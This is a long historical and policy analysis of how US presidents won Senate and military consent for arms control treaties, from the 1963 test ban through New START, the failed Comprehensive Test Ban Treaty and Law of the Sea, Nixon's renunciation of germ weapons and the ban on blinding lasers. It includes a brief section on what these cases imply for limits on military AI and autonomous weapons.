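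The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Fifteen supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Kennedy could not know the margin when he wrote the letter, and the letter helped to produce it, so the margin is weak evidence that he conceded more than he needed to. McCone had predicted in July that a protest by the chiefs would carry little weight, but if they had opposed the treaty, Dirksen might have opposed it too, and other Republicans might have followed him.

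### Testing moves underground

The United States kept testing underground for another 29 years, until its last test in September 1992. Kimball and Boese write that the treaty did not impede American or Soviet weapons development but "merely drove it underground". Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 1971 that without the tests the country would have had missiles that were at best "a fraction as effective" against defended targets as its new Poseidon and Minuteman III.

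The chiefs were only partly responsible for the continued testing. Underground tests stayed legal because Moscow and Washington could not agree on inspections, and the United States had already resumed underground testing in September 1961, after a Soviet test series ended an informal pause. The administration would probably have continued testing even if it had owed the chiefs nothing. But the safeguards made continued testing a commitment to the Senate, which a later president would have had to break in order to test less.

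The treaty achieved its main purpose of reducing radioactive fallout, although France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. This success worked against those who wanted a complete ban. Kimball and Boese argue that public pressure for further limits weakened once the explosions were out of sight. The treaty seems to have made the public less insistent on disarmament, rather than making the West less willing to arm itself, as the chiefs had feared.

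The chiefs also asked for less over the years. In 1976, President Gerald Ford reduced readiness for atmospheric tests to a "basic capability", because the underground programme had made such tests less important and readiness was expensive. When the Senate approved two further testing treaties in 1990, it asked only for "effective" underground tests instead of aggressive ones. Congress banned spending on atmospheric readiness in 1993. According to Medalia, Bill Clinton still attached six safeguards to his support for the complete test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

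### SALT I and the weapon left out

In 1972, President Richard Nixon accepted demands for new weapons in return for the military's consent to SALT I, a pair of agreements with the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites. The Interim Agreement restricted the building of new land-based and submarine-based long-range missiles for five years, but allowed some replacement and modernisation. Late in the process, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded more modern forces. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase other parts of the defence budget, as Kreps and colleagues recount.

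This concession to the chiefs probably did little to change American policy, since Nixon had already asked for more money for Trident before the agreements were complete. He may not have needed it to win the Senate vote either, since by January 1972 the administration was hearing that no more than 20 senators would oppose a deal. But Nixon wanted more than a bare two-thirds majority, and the chiefs' backing helped him with conservatives. He told an aide to assure them that "the military totally supports what we are doing". The Senate approved each agreement by 88 votes to 2.

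The more important concession cost no money. The chiefs would not support a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, and SALT I left it out. A country could therefore keep to a limit on missiles and still add warheads to each one. The United States led in this technology, while the Soviet Union had more missiles. Poseidon and Minuteman III both carried multiple warheads, so the underground tests that the chiefs had secured in 1963 helped to perfect weapons that SALT I did not ban. The chiefs' objection was only part of the reason for the omission, and Moscow might have refused a ban anyway.

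Nixon also made a concession on personnel. Soon after the Senate approved SALT I, his administration purged ACDA, the government's arms control agency. Kreps and colleagues say that the purge was partly meant to placate hawks and also suited the administration. This kind of concession doesn't change the finished agreement, but it makes it harder to find advocates for the next one.

### SALT II and a price that kept rising

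Jimmy Carter inherited Nixon's promises when he became president in 1977 and cancelled one of them, the B-1 bomber. Critics took this as evidence that he was weak on defence, so when he signed SALT II in June 1979, he was under more pressure than Nixon had been to prove he was not. Two days after the 1978 congressional elections, Madeleine Albright, the National Security Council's liaison to Congress, had written to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the administration would have to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

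The chiefs supported the treaty by the time the hearings began. An anonymous Pentagon official wrote that they had used SALT II as a lever for stronger defences, in what he called a "silent bargaining process". But Carter had already lost the support of one important officer. To please Senator Henry Jackson, a leading Democratic hawk, his administration had let Jackson's protégé, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, represent the chiefs on the negotiating team. Rowny resigned on the eve of the summit at which Carter signed the treaty, and Jackson compared the deal to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. By including a critic in the talks, Carter had given him direct knowledge of them and a public occasion to break with them.

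Senator Sam Nunn then asked for more than the chiefs had. He would support the treaty if defence spending rose by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, instead of the 3 per cent Carter had requested. Carter resisted in July, conceded part of the increase in October and announced a rise of about 4 per cent on 12 December. Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that the United States was still losing ground to the Soviet Union. Carter was also under pressure from the left, as three senators had warned him in March not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building more of the arms it did not cover.

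While they bargained, events made the treaty look less safe. In August 1979 a dispute broke out over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which delayed the hearings and raised doubts about American intelligence. In November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty that month, by 9 votes to 6. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter asked the Senate to stop considering it.

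Dan Caldwell, a historian of the treaty whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes that the Senate would have approved it in the second half of August. If he is right, the months of argument over money hurt the treaty's chances, although the Cuban dispute also caused delay. Carter also announced the extra spending before the Senate had voted, and nothing tied it to the treaty's fate. The formal model of these bargains assumes instead that a treaty and its payment take effect or fail together.

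### New START and the $85 billion

Barack Obama expected an easier Senate vote on New START in 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, a modest change from the 1,700 to 2,200 allowed under George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, which the Senate had approved unanimously. By some counts Obama's cuts were smaller than Bush's, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried.

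Obama made large concessions to get the New START treaty through the Senate. When he submitted it in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear forces and the laboratories and plants that support them. This was meant to satisfy Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican on whom colleagues relied. Obama agreed that some modernisation was necessary but said he would have preferred to spend less. After Republicans gained seats in November, he added $4.1 billion, which took the total to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defence.

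Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won over another Republican, Bob Corker. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly backed the treaty, as did five former Republican secretaries of state. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, so seven supporters could have defeated it by switching sides.

Unlike in 1963, senators rather than the chiefs made most of the visible demands, and the administration used Cartwright's endorsement to help persuade them. The armed forces gained from the modernisation whether or not they had asked for it. A president who secures the military's support early may therefore still have to fund military programmes to win over senators who support the military.

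### When payments help and when they cancel the limit

Supporters of side payments can cite New START. The margin was narrow, few Republicans supported the treaty, and the money gave undecided senators a reason to vote for it. Medalia argues similarly that debate over a treaty's merits often changes few votes, while bargaining over safeguards often changes some, because senators can adjust a promise but not a fact about Soviet bombs. But the promise has to be believable. Opponents of a complete test ban argued that the government had neglected the existing safeguards and would neglect new ones too.

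The opposing argument is that a president gains nothing by promising more weapons to win support for a treaty. Kreps and colleagues expect a hawkish senator to ask for enough extra military effort outside the treaty to reduce the overall cut to a level the senator accepts. If a treaty would cut military spending by $10 billion and the senator will accept a cut of only $4 billion, the president has to promise $6 billion for other programmes. A smaller treaty without that promise would have saved the same $4 billion. By this measure, the promise achieves something only if the rival would have rejected the smaller treaty and so made no cuts.

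But total spending is a poor measure of a treaty meant to stop one particular harm. A concession to the armed forces cancels a limit when it gives them another way to do what the limit was supposed to prevent. The test ban reduced fallout, and underground testing did not reverse that. The ban did much less to slow weapons development, because underground tests produced many of the same improvements. New START capped the number of deployed warheads, and the $85 billion paid for newer weapons without raising the cap.

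Paying the military for its consent is most useful when the votes to approve an agreement are in doubt, the rival will not accept a weaker text and the money does not fund a substitute for the restricted weapon. SALT I barely met the first condition, because Nixon already had the votes. Leaving a limit out of a treaty, as SALT I left out a ban on multiple warheads, can do more damage than a large budget increase. Congress can cut a budget the next year, but adding a limit to a treaty requires the other country's agreement.

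### Payments for limits on AI

Nuclear safeguards can't simply be copied for AI, because software is easier to develop in secret and faster to put back into use. Atmospheric testing required ships, aircraft, instruments and trained crews, so staying ready to resume it was expensive, and that readiness declined when governments stopped paying. A military that kept finished software for autonomous attack in reserve might need only an update to install it on weapons it already had. A promise of readiness could therefore make a ban on autonomous weapons almost meaningless, even though it did little harm to the 1963 test ban treaty.

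If a treaty banned field trials of such weapons but allowed unlimited simulated ones, developers could keep improving them out of sight, much as underground testing allowed continued work on nuclear bombs. Differences between simulation and combat would slow this work, but nobody can be sure by how much.

| Promise to the armed forces | Likely effect on the limit |
|---|---|
| Better intelligence on whether rivals comply | Strengthens it, as the fourth safeguard did in 1963 |
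| More human operators, or equipment that people control | Leaves a ban on autonomous weapons intact and replaces some of what the forces lose |
| Money to test AI systems for faults and protect them from theft | Leaves the limit intact, if the work does not become weapons development |
| Unlimited research and simulated trials | Could undo a limit on capability, but not a rule that covers only use in combat |
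| Finished autonomous software held in reserve | Could undo a ban very quickly |
| An exemption for secret programmes | Undoes the limit wherever those programmes do the restricted work |

Safety rules for frontier AI companies leave more room for harmless concessions to the military, because they need not restrict the armed forces. For example, a government could promise the Pentagon early access to models that have passed their safety tests, or pay for secure computers to run them. But letting companies skip the tests for any model with a military customer would weaken the rules, because they could then sell the same model to the public untested.

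## When military advice is divided, and when it is united and fails

In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it. The treaty, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left legal. Forty-eight senators voted for it, 19 short of the 67 it needed, while 51 voted against and one answered "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). The Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999).

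Earlier presidents had made concessions to win the chiefs' support. Clinton had that support, but other people with similar credentials opposed him.

### Two lists of experts

The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) in their annual statement to Congress in February 1999, on condition that six safeguards came with it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for prompt CTBT ratification* (1999) reproduces the passage. David Jones, William Crowe, Colin Powell and John Shalikashvili, former chairmen who had served under presidents from Carter to Clinton, had already jointly endorsed the treaty. International Information Programs' *Statements Supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* includes their endorsement. The serving chairman, General Henry Shelton, told senators that the world would be safer with the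 treaty than without it. Defense Secretary William Cohen also testified in favour, although he had opposed a test ban as a senator.

At the hearing printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, named former officials who opposed the treaty. He listed six former defence secretaries, two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs (Thomas Moorer and John Vessey) and four former directors of central intelligence, including James Woolsey and John Deutch, who had both worked for Clinton. Senator Joseph Biden offered to "duel on who supports what" and replied with several pages of supporters, among them another former intelligence director, Stansfield Turner.

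The six former defence secretaries who signed the letter had all held the post under Republican presidents: James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney, Frank Carlucci, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird. The officers and intelligence directors divided less neatly by party, since Powell and Crowe had been chairmen under Republicans.

The six secretaries made their case in a letter printed in the Washington Times' *Former Defense Chiefs Oppose Pact* (1999). Nuclear weapons decay, they wrote, and about a third of the American designs fielded since 1958 had needed test explosions to solve problems found after deployment. The government planned to replace testing with experiments and computer simulation, an approach known as stockpile stewardship, but the secretaries argued that nobody could know whether to trust the simulations without checking them against real tests. They also thought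 cheating was likely, because setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity can weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 70.

Supporters and opponents accepted many of the same facts and drew opposite conclusions from them.

| What both sides accepted | Supporters' conclusion | Opponents' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Some small tests would escape detection | Tests that small could not undermine the American deterrent | Tests below one kiloton can be militarily useful |
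| Nobody would know for about ten years whether stewardship could replace testing | The United States could withdraw and test if it failed | Confidence in the weapons would fall, and withdrawing would alarm allies |
| A country can build a basic bomb without testing it | The treaty would still slow the development of advanced weapons | The treaty would not stop the countries that worried Washington most |

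The experts therefore disagreed less about physics than about how much risk to accept, and a former defence secretary has no more authority on that question than a senator. The argument about small tests has continued. *Proceedings December 2025* (2026) cites a State Department finding that Russia has conducted small nuclear tests since it renewed its moratorium in 1996.

### Guarded scientists and an unfinished estimate

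The directors of the three weapons laboratories, who had to certify the arsenal every year, were probably the most useful witnesses for an undecided senator. In February 1998 they told Clinton they were confident that stewardship would maintain the deterrent without testing. They were more guarded when they testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999.

Browne of Los Alamos was still confident in stockpile stewardship, provided it had full and lasting support, but budget shortfalls and a growing number of faults in the weapons were reducing his confidence each year (*Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, 1999). Bruce Tarter of Livermore gave stewardship an "excellent chance" but said it was "not a sure thing" (*Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, 1999). Paul Robinson of Sandia had the most doubts. He wrote that to give up testing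 was "to live with uncertainty", and that nobody could verify a ban that covered even the smallest explosions (*Statement of C. Paul Robinson, Director Sandia National Laboratories*, 1999). He also pointed out a weakness in the directors' earlier endorsements. They had called stewardship the best way to maintain the weapons without testing, but the government had told them to consider only that case.

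Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, then asked the directors whether they were "on board" with the treaty. They said yes, if the Senate wrote all six safeguards into its resolution and Congress paid for stewardship in full. In a joint statement the next day, they repeated that they were confident in a fully supported programme. Both opponents and supporters of the treaty could therefore quote the directors accurately, by citing either their doubts or their conclusion. The directors also had an interest in warning about funding. Stewardship cost about $4.5 billion a year, and Tarter complained that every year since it began, it had received less than the administration requested. Senators could not easily tell how much of the directors' caution was about the budget rather than plutonium.

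Senator John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, used the analogy of a car to explain his own objection. A mechanic can replace the worn parts, he said, but nobody knows whether the car will start until someone turns the key (Ellis, 1999, *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions*).

The intelligence agencies took no public side, but their analysts weakened the case for the treaty by deciding to redo their 1997 estimate of how well the United States could monitor a test ban. Warner told the Senate on 6 October 1999 that new information had led the analysts to begin the new estimate on their own initiative, and that they expected to finish it late that year or early the next (Congressional Record, 1999). Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, thought it was certain to be more pessimistic, but he made clear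 that he was not speaking for his whole committee, whose members disagreed.

Levin, by contrast, said in *Testimony of Senators Robert Kerrey (D-NE), Carl Levin (D-MI), Richard Shelby (R-AL)* (1999) that Cohen and Shelton had seen the latest intelligence and still supported the treaty. He gave the unfinished estimate as a reason to postpone the vote, but the Senate voted without waiting for it.

### How a split helps the side that wants no treaty

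Divided advice does most damage to a treaty when the experts' opinions cancel out, leaving a senator no more confident than before. In the earlier model of treaty votes, an endorsement from a military chief with some loyalty to the president raises the hawkish senator's estimate of the probability that a treaty is safe from 50 to 67 per cent, above the 59 per cent needed for a yes vote. A former defence secretary who judges independently might then oppose the treaty. If the former secretary would object to every unsafe treaty and half of all safe ones, this opposition lowers the estimate back to 50 per cent, and the senator votes no.

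Real senators could also decide how to vote first and then rely on the witnesses who agreed with them. Arlen Specter, one of the four Republicans who voted for the treaty, recalled in the Congressional Record (1999) that Warner had told Republican colleagues that the hearings had produced an adequate record for voting no. When Specter asked him about it later, Warner agreed that the record was also adequate for voting yes.

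Warner said he resolved the doubt against the treaty because the case for a permanent commitment affecting vital security should be "beyond any reasonable doubt", the standard for convicting a criminal. Few treaties could pass that test if respected people testified on both sides.

Because the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, doubts can defeat a treaty more easily than an ordinary bill. According to *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999), supporters thought by September that they needed about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators. That implies they already had about 52 votes, enough to pass an ordinary bill, but an even split among 24 undecided senators would have left the treaty three votes short. The supporters' estimate was too optimistic, but the arithmetic shows how a treaty can fail when neither side wins the argument.

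In this case, doubt protected a status quo that was already a kind of test ban. The United States had observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992, and most of the opponents did not want to end it. Warner saw "no technical urgency" to resume testing, according to International Information Programs. He and others were content to continue the moratorium from year to year but refused to make it permanent.

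Retired officials spoke more freely than serving ones, and senators on both sides knew it. Warner thought the officers in uniform had the hardest time at the hearings because they wanted to support their commander in chief. Specter asked Shelton whether working for Clinton had affected his judgement. Shelton answered that his views were honest and that he could retire rather than state views he did not hold. Levin considered such answers conclusive. Those who doubted them could turn to six former secretaries, who did not work for Clinton.

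But retired officers have drawbacks as witnesses too. Vessey had left the chairmanship fourteen years earlier, and in his letter to Warner he argued for developing new nuclear weapons, an aim the administration did not share. Shelton and Cohen had read the current intelligence. Senators had to choose between better-informed witnesses and more independent ones. American officers already disagree in public about military AI, so the Senate could face the same choice over an AI treaty.

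### Party and timetable

Many supporters of the treaty thought expert opinion had little to do with its defeat. Forty-four Democrats and four Republicans voted for it, and 50 Republicans and one independent, a former Republican, voted against it. Clinton called the vote "partisan politics of the worst kind".

The timetable supports him. Helms refused to hold hearings for two years because he wanted Clinton to submit two unrelated agreements first. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to demand action, and in September one of them threatened to hold up other Senate business. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had counted votes and was fairly sure he had the 34 he needed to defeat the treaty. He offered a quick vote, and the Democrats accepted on 1 October because they feared there would be no vote until 2001 otherwise. In the twelve days available, the Senate held three days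 of hearings, only one of them in the Foreign Relations Committee, whereas the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s had received 23 days of committee hearings. Each party leader could offer only one amendment, so senators could not write conditions to suit individual doubters, as they had with earlier treaties.

The White House campaign was also late. Clinton had not appointed a coordinator, though he had done so for NATO enlargement in 1998. On 6 October, he held a White House event with Shelton, other members of the Joint Chiefs and three former chairmen (Clinton (1999), in *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, thanked them for coming). The event showed impressive military support for the treaty, but senators of both parties were already discussing postponement, and the treaty was probably already lost.

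The best evidence of party discipline comes from the last two days. Sixty-two senators, at least 17 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking to put off the vote until the next Congress. Yet when the Democrats tried to set the treaty aside with a procedural motion that needed only a simple majority, they lost by 55 votes to 45. Lott had not given Republicans permission to support the motion, and Republicans who had signed the letter voted against it.

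Lott denied that politics played any part. He said that thoughtful senators had concluded the treaty was flawed and unverifiable, and that the administration had demanded a vote before doing its own lobbying. He had a point about the lobbying, because Senator Jon Kyl and Schlesinger had been lobbying Republican senators since early September. Expert opposition may therefore already have contributed to the majority Lott counted before the hearings began.

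Other votes from the same period help to separate the two explanations, because they show that Republicans did not reject every treaty Clinton sent them. In April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 29 Republicans in favour and 26 against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 51*). A year later 45 Republicans voted to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO and nine voted against (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 117*).

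The chemical weapons treaty is a closer comparison than the NATO vote, which limited no weapons. Experts had divided over that treaty too, with some of the same people opposed, but the split was not enough to defeat it. The serving chiefs supported it, while Schlesinger, Rumsfeld and Weinberger testified against it. The main differences were political. The Senate had put off the vote until after the 1996 presidential election and used the time to add conditions, as Levin reminded his colleagues in 1999, and Lott voted for the treaty.

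Party leadership and the calendar therefore better explain why the test ban fell so far short. The division among experts probably mattered most to a few Republicans, such as Richard Lugar, who usually supported arms control and whom undecided colleagues followed. Lugar announced that he would vote no, though he regretted the "abrupt and truncated" debate. He would have found that vote harder to justify if the former secretaries had stayed silent. A few others might have joined the four Republicans in favour, but it is hard to see where another 19 votes would have come from.

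### Shalikashvili's review

Clinton then asked General John Shalikashvili, who had endorsed the treaty and chaired the Joint Chiefs from 1993 to 1997, to find out what might change senators' minds. In his January 2001 review, Shalikashvili concluded that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable indefinitely if future governments provided enough money and oversight. He recommended steadier budgets for stewardship, more attention to faults that might appear soon, and advice from scientists outside the programme. He also proposed that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years, to answer the objection that it was permanent. Until the Senate approved the treaty, he advised, the country should continue the moratorium and help to build the treaty's monitoring network.

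Spring (2001), in *The Shalikashvili Report on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, replied for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, with eight objections. Several of them were that better management could not show whether simulation could replace testing. Spring quoted a senior Los Alamos weapons designer, Merri Wood, who called stewardship without testing "a religious exercise, not science". He also argued that the right to withdraw from the treaty would be of little use. If Shalikashvili thought that ending a voluntary moratorium would do too much diplomatic harm, leaving a treaty would do more, and officials would be tempted to overlook faults in the weapons rather than recommend withdrawal.

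Spring's strongest argument is the one about withdrawal, because it applies even if every laboratory director is honest. His prediction that the United States could not maintain its weapons without testing has held up less well, since the laboratories kept certifying them without explosive tests for the next two decades. This supports Shalikashvili on the main technical question, but it also shows that the country could refrain from testing without joining the treaty.

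The review was unlikely to succeed, whatever its merits. Shalikashvili had testified for the treaty in 1999, so his conclusion was unsurprising, and Kyl dismissed the report as recycling arguments the Senate had already rejected. The report also came out two weeks before George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty, became president. Two of the six secretaries who had signed the letter against the treaty then took office, Cheney as vice-president and Rumsfeld as defence secretary. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

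### The commanders agree and the Senate does not vote

In 2012, thirteen years after the test-ban defeat, a Democratic administration asked the Senate to approve the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, with no visible division among the military leaders supporting it. The convention, concluded in 1982, sets out how far a country's waters extend, where foreign ships and aircraft may pass, and who may exploit the seabed. Ronald Reagan refused to sign it because he objected to its rules on deep-sea mining. Other governments agreed to change those rules in 1994, and Bill Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that year. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not take it up either time.

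John Kerry, who then chaired the committee, tried again in 2012. On 23 May General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified in favour of the convention alongside the secretaries of state and defence. On 14 June six more four-star officers also testified in favour: Admiral James Winnefeld, the vice chairman; the heads of the navy and the Coast Guard; and the commanders responsible for the Pacific, North America and military transport.

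The officers wanted a treaty because the navy's rights of passage otherwise rest largely on custom, which other states can try to change by how they act. Dempsey argued that membership would strengthen the legal basis for American operations and offer ways to settle disputes without force. Admiral Samuel Locklear, the Pacific commander, was dealing with Chinese claims in the South China Sea, and Admiral Robert Papp of the Coast Guard was dealing with growing traffic in the Arctic. No serving commander publicly opposed joining.

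Rumsfeld, who had signed the letter against the test ban thirteen years earlier, testified against the convention later the same day. He was more concerned about the royalties American companies would owe an international authority for seabed minerals than about ships.

On 16 July, Republican senators Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire announced that they would vote no. That brought the number of declared opponents to 34, all Republicans and just enough to block the convention. Portman and Ayotte doubted that international tribunals and the seabed authority would serve American interests better than the country's own negotiations. Kerry had already said he would wait until after the November elections to hold a vote, and it never took place.

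The 34 senators who opposed the Law of the Sea convention could do so without disputing the commanders' military judgement. They objected mainly over sovereignty, lawsuits and royalties, on which the commanders had no special knowledge. They could also point out that American warships were already using the sea lanes, since Reagan had announced in 1983 that the United States would follow the convention's navigation rules without joining it. The commanders replied that customary law might not protect those rights for ever, but senators could ignore that warning without any immediate effect on American ships.

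Party mattered in 2012 as well. It was an election year, and commentators were naming Portman and Ayotte as possible running mates for Mitt Romney. Lugar, the senior Republican on the committee, had hesitated over the test ban and then opposed it, but he supported the convention. He was the Republican best placed to vouch for it, yet he had lost his primary in Indiana on 8 May, two weeks before the first hearing. His colleagues had just seen that his long record of expertise did not protect him from their own party's voters.

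### Is military consensus necessary or sufficient?

The Law of the Sea Convention shows that a treaty can fail even when serving commanders agree in supporting it. This casts doubt on whether the test ban would have passed in 1999 if the experts had agreed. Opponents of the convention had no military objections to cite in 2012, so they relied on legal and economic ones. The test ban's opponents could probably have done something similar.

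A treaty can pass without consensus among experts. The test ban failed when experts disagreed, but two other treaties passed despite prominent opponents from the defence establishment.

| Treaty | Serving chiefs | Prominent opponents from defence | Republican Senate leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | For, with safeguards | The commander of the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles | For | 80–19 |
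| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | For | Three former defence secretaries | For | 74–26 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | For, with safeguards | Six former defence secretaries, two former chairmen | Against | 48–51 |
| Law of the Sea, 2012 | For | One former defence secretary | Did not support it | No vote |

In all four cases a Democratic president needed Republican votes, and the treaties that passed were the ones the Republican leader supported. These cases show that a treaty can pass despite a split among experts if the other party's leaders support it. Four cases cannot prove that the leader's support was decisive, since leaders often follow their members and Lott counted votes before he acted.

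The 1999 and 2012 cases don't show whether a treaty needs the serving chiefs' support, because the chiefs supported both treaties. Testing that would require a president to send the Senate an arms treaty that the chiefs openly opposed, and presidents usually drop or rewrite such a treaty first.

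## How a weapon's usefulness shapes the military position on banning it

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons by executive order, without asking the Senate, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised him to keep them. The chiefs did not fight the decision very hard. One explanation is that they had little use for the weapons. More generally, on this view, armed forces accept limits on weapons that they find useless, cannot control or would hate an enemy to have, and resist limits on weapons they plan to use.

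The claim that militaries accept bans on weapons of little use can easily become circular, because anyone can call a weapon useless once the generals have agreed to give it up. Testing it requires evidence from before the decision, such as how many of the weapons the forces bought and whether their war plans relied on them.

### Nixon and germ weapons, 1969

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review that led to Nixon's decision. On 30 April 1969 he wrote that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". In *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered a study by the agencies involved, due by 5 September. The Pentagon was late with its part, and Kissinger allowed another month, according to the document list in the State Department's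 *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

Scientists were already pressing for a ban on biological weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) recounts that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Kissinger, a former colleague, studies of the weapons' high risks and limited usefulness. The President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, endorsed that advice in a memo to Kissinger on 22 October.

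Eight days later Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy defended the chiefs' position at a meeting in the White House Situation Room. The minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that the chiefs wanted to keep a full capability, including lethal agents, and that the other agencies opposed this or were about to. Kissinger asked why the country would need germ weapons if it was already using nuclear ones in a war. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. When Kissinger wondered whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, Vannoy said that the population could be prepared.

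Vannoy made a better argument about the future. If a treaty sharply limited nuclear arms, he said, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal and have nothing to match it. He also suggested troops could take an island after spreading a disease that gave people a high fever for a week or ten days. Vincent McRae of the White House science office answered that the government had little data on whether this would work. He thought soldiers would rarely choose germs anyway, because the diseases take time to develop and affect people unpredictably.

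The American stockpile supported McRae's view. Vannoy told the meeting that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological agents. But the chiefs said they needed eight tons of chemical weapons per division per day, and Vannoy said they would fight to keep that capability.

General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put their case to Nixon at a meeting on 18 November. The minutes appear in Mauroni's document collection, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). Wheeler argued that the biological programme deterred attack and was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could begin production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. DuBridge doubted that the weapons would be useful for retaliation, because an attack might take two weeks to become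 apparent and the response another two weeks to take effect. Later in the meeting, Wheeler conceded that the chiefs did not "feel as strongly" about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence.

Laird wanted to renounce biological warfare partly to protect chemical weapons. He complained that opponents of biological weapons also attacked chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence, and he warned that the country was close to losing its chemical capability. On 25 November Nixon renounced every method of biological warfare and confined research to defence, though his order still let researchers study offensive uses as far as defence required. He kept chemical weapons, which the chiefs cared about more, for deterrence and retaliation. He promised not to use them first, but the promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

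The weapon's low usefulness left the chiefs with no allies in the government and little reason to fight, but it was not enough by itself to make them consent. A weapon that costs $7 million a year may be worth keeping for an unlikely emergency if nothing else is at stake. The chiefs also had no hearing at which to bargain, because Nixon was only changing his own government's policy. He expected the armed services committees in Congress to oppose him, but he did not need their votes.

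The weapon's low value also made verification less important. Vannoy said that without inspectors on the ground the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce germ weapons, and the CIA's representative agreed. A statement like that seriously harmed efforts to ban all nuclear tests. But William Cargo of the State Department pointed out that verification mattered less if the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons worldwide, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

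Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out, so it is misleading to call them "useless". They added little to a nuclear arsenal but could have added a great deal to the arsenal of a country without nuclear weapons. The same article suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that germ weapons were not worth having. It also names criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam as a motive, which was unrelated to the weapons' value. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) likewise attributes the renunciation to several factors, and traces some unintended consequences.

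A second decision, on toxins, fits the claim better. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and officials had not settled whether Nixon's order covered them. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, but Wampler's documents show that the chiefs thought only one toxin deserved further research, and that one made people ill without usually killing them. Nixon gave up toxin weapons in February 1970.

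### Blinding lasers, 1995

American military lawyers considered it legal to aim a laser at an enemy's eyes. In a memorandum reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, they wrote that no specific rule prohibited laser weapons and that a weapon is not unlawful merely because it disables people. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the United States was one of the main opponents of a ban as governments prepared to discuss one in Vienna in September 1995.

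Defense Secretary William Perry reversed this position on 1 September. He prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them. The day before, the government had approved a $16.8 million contract for fifty laser guns that clipped onto a rifle. According to the army, they could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away.

The laser gun remained legal because of the words "unenhanced vision". The army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, not people. But binoculars and gunsights concentrate a laser beam on the eye behind them, so a soldier who used the gun against someone looking through binoculars would blind them. Army lawyers had concluded in 1994 that a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not cover the gun.

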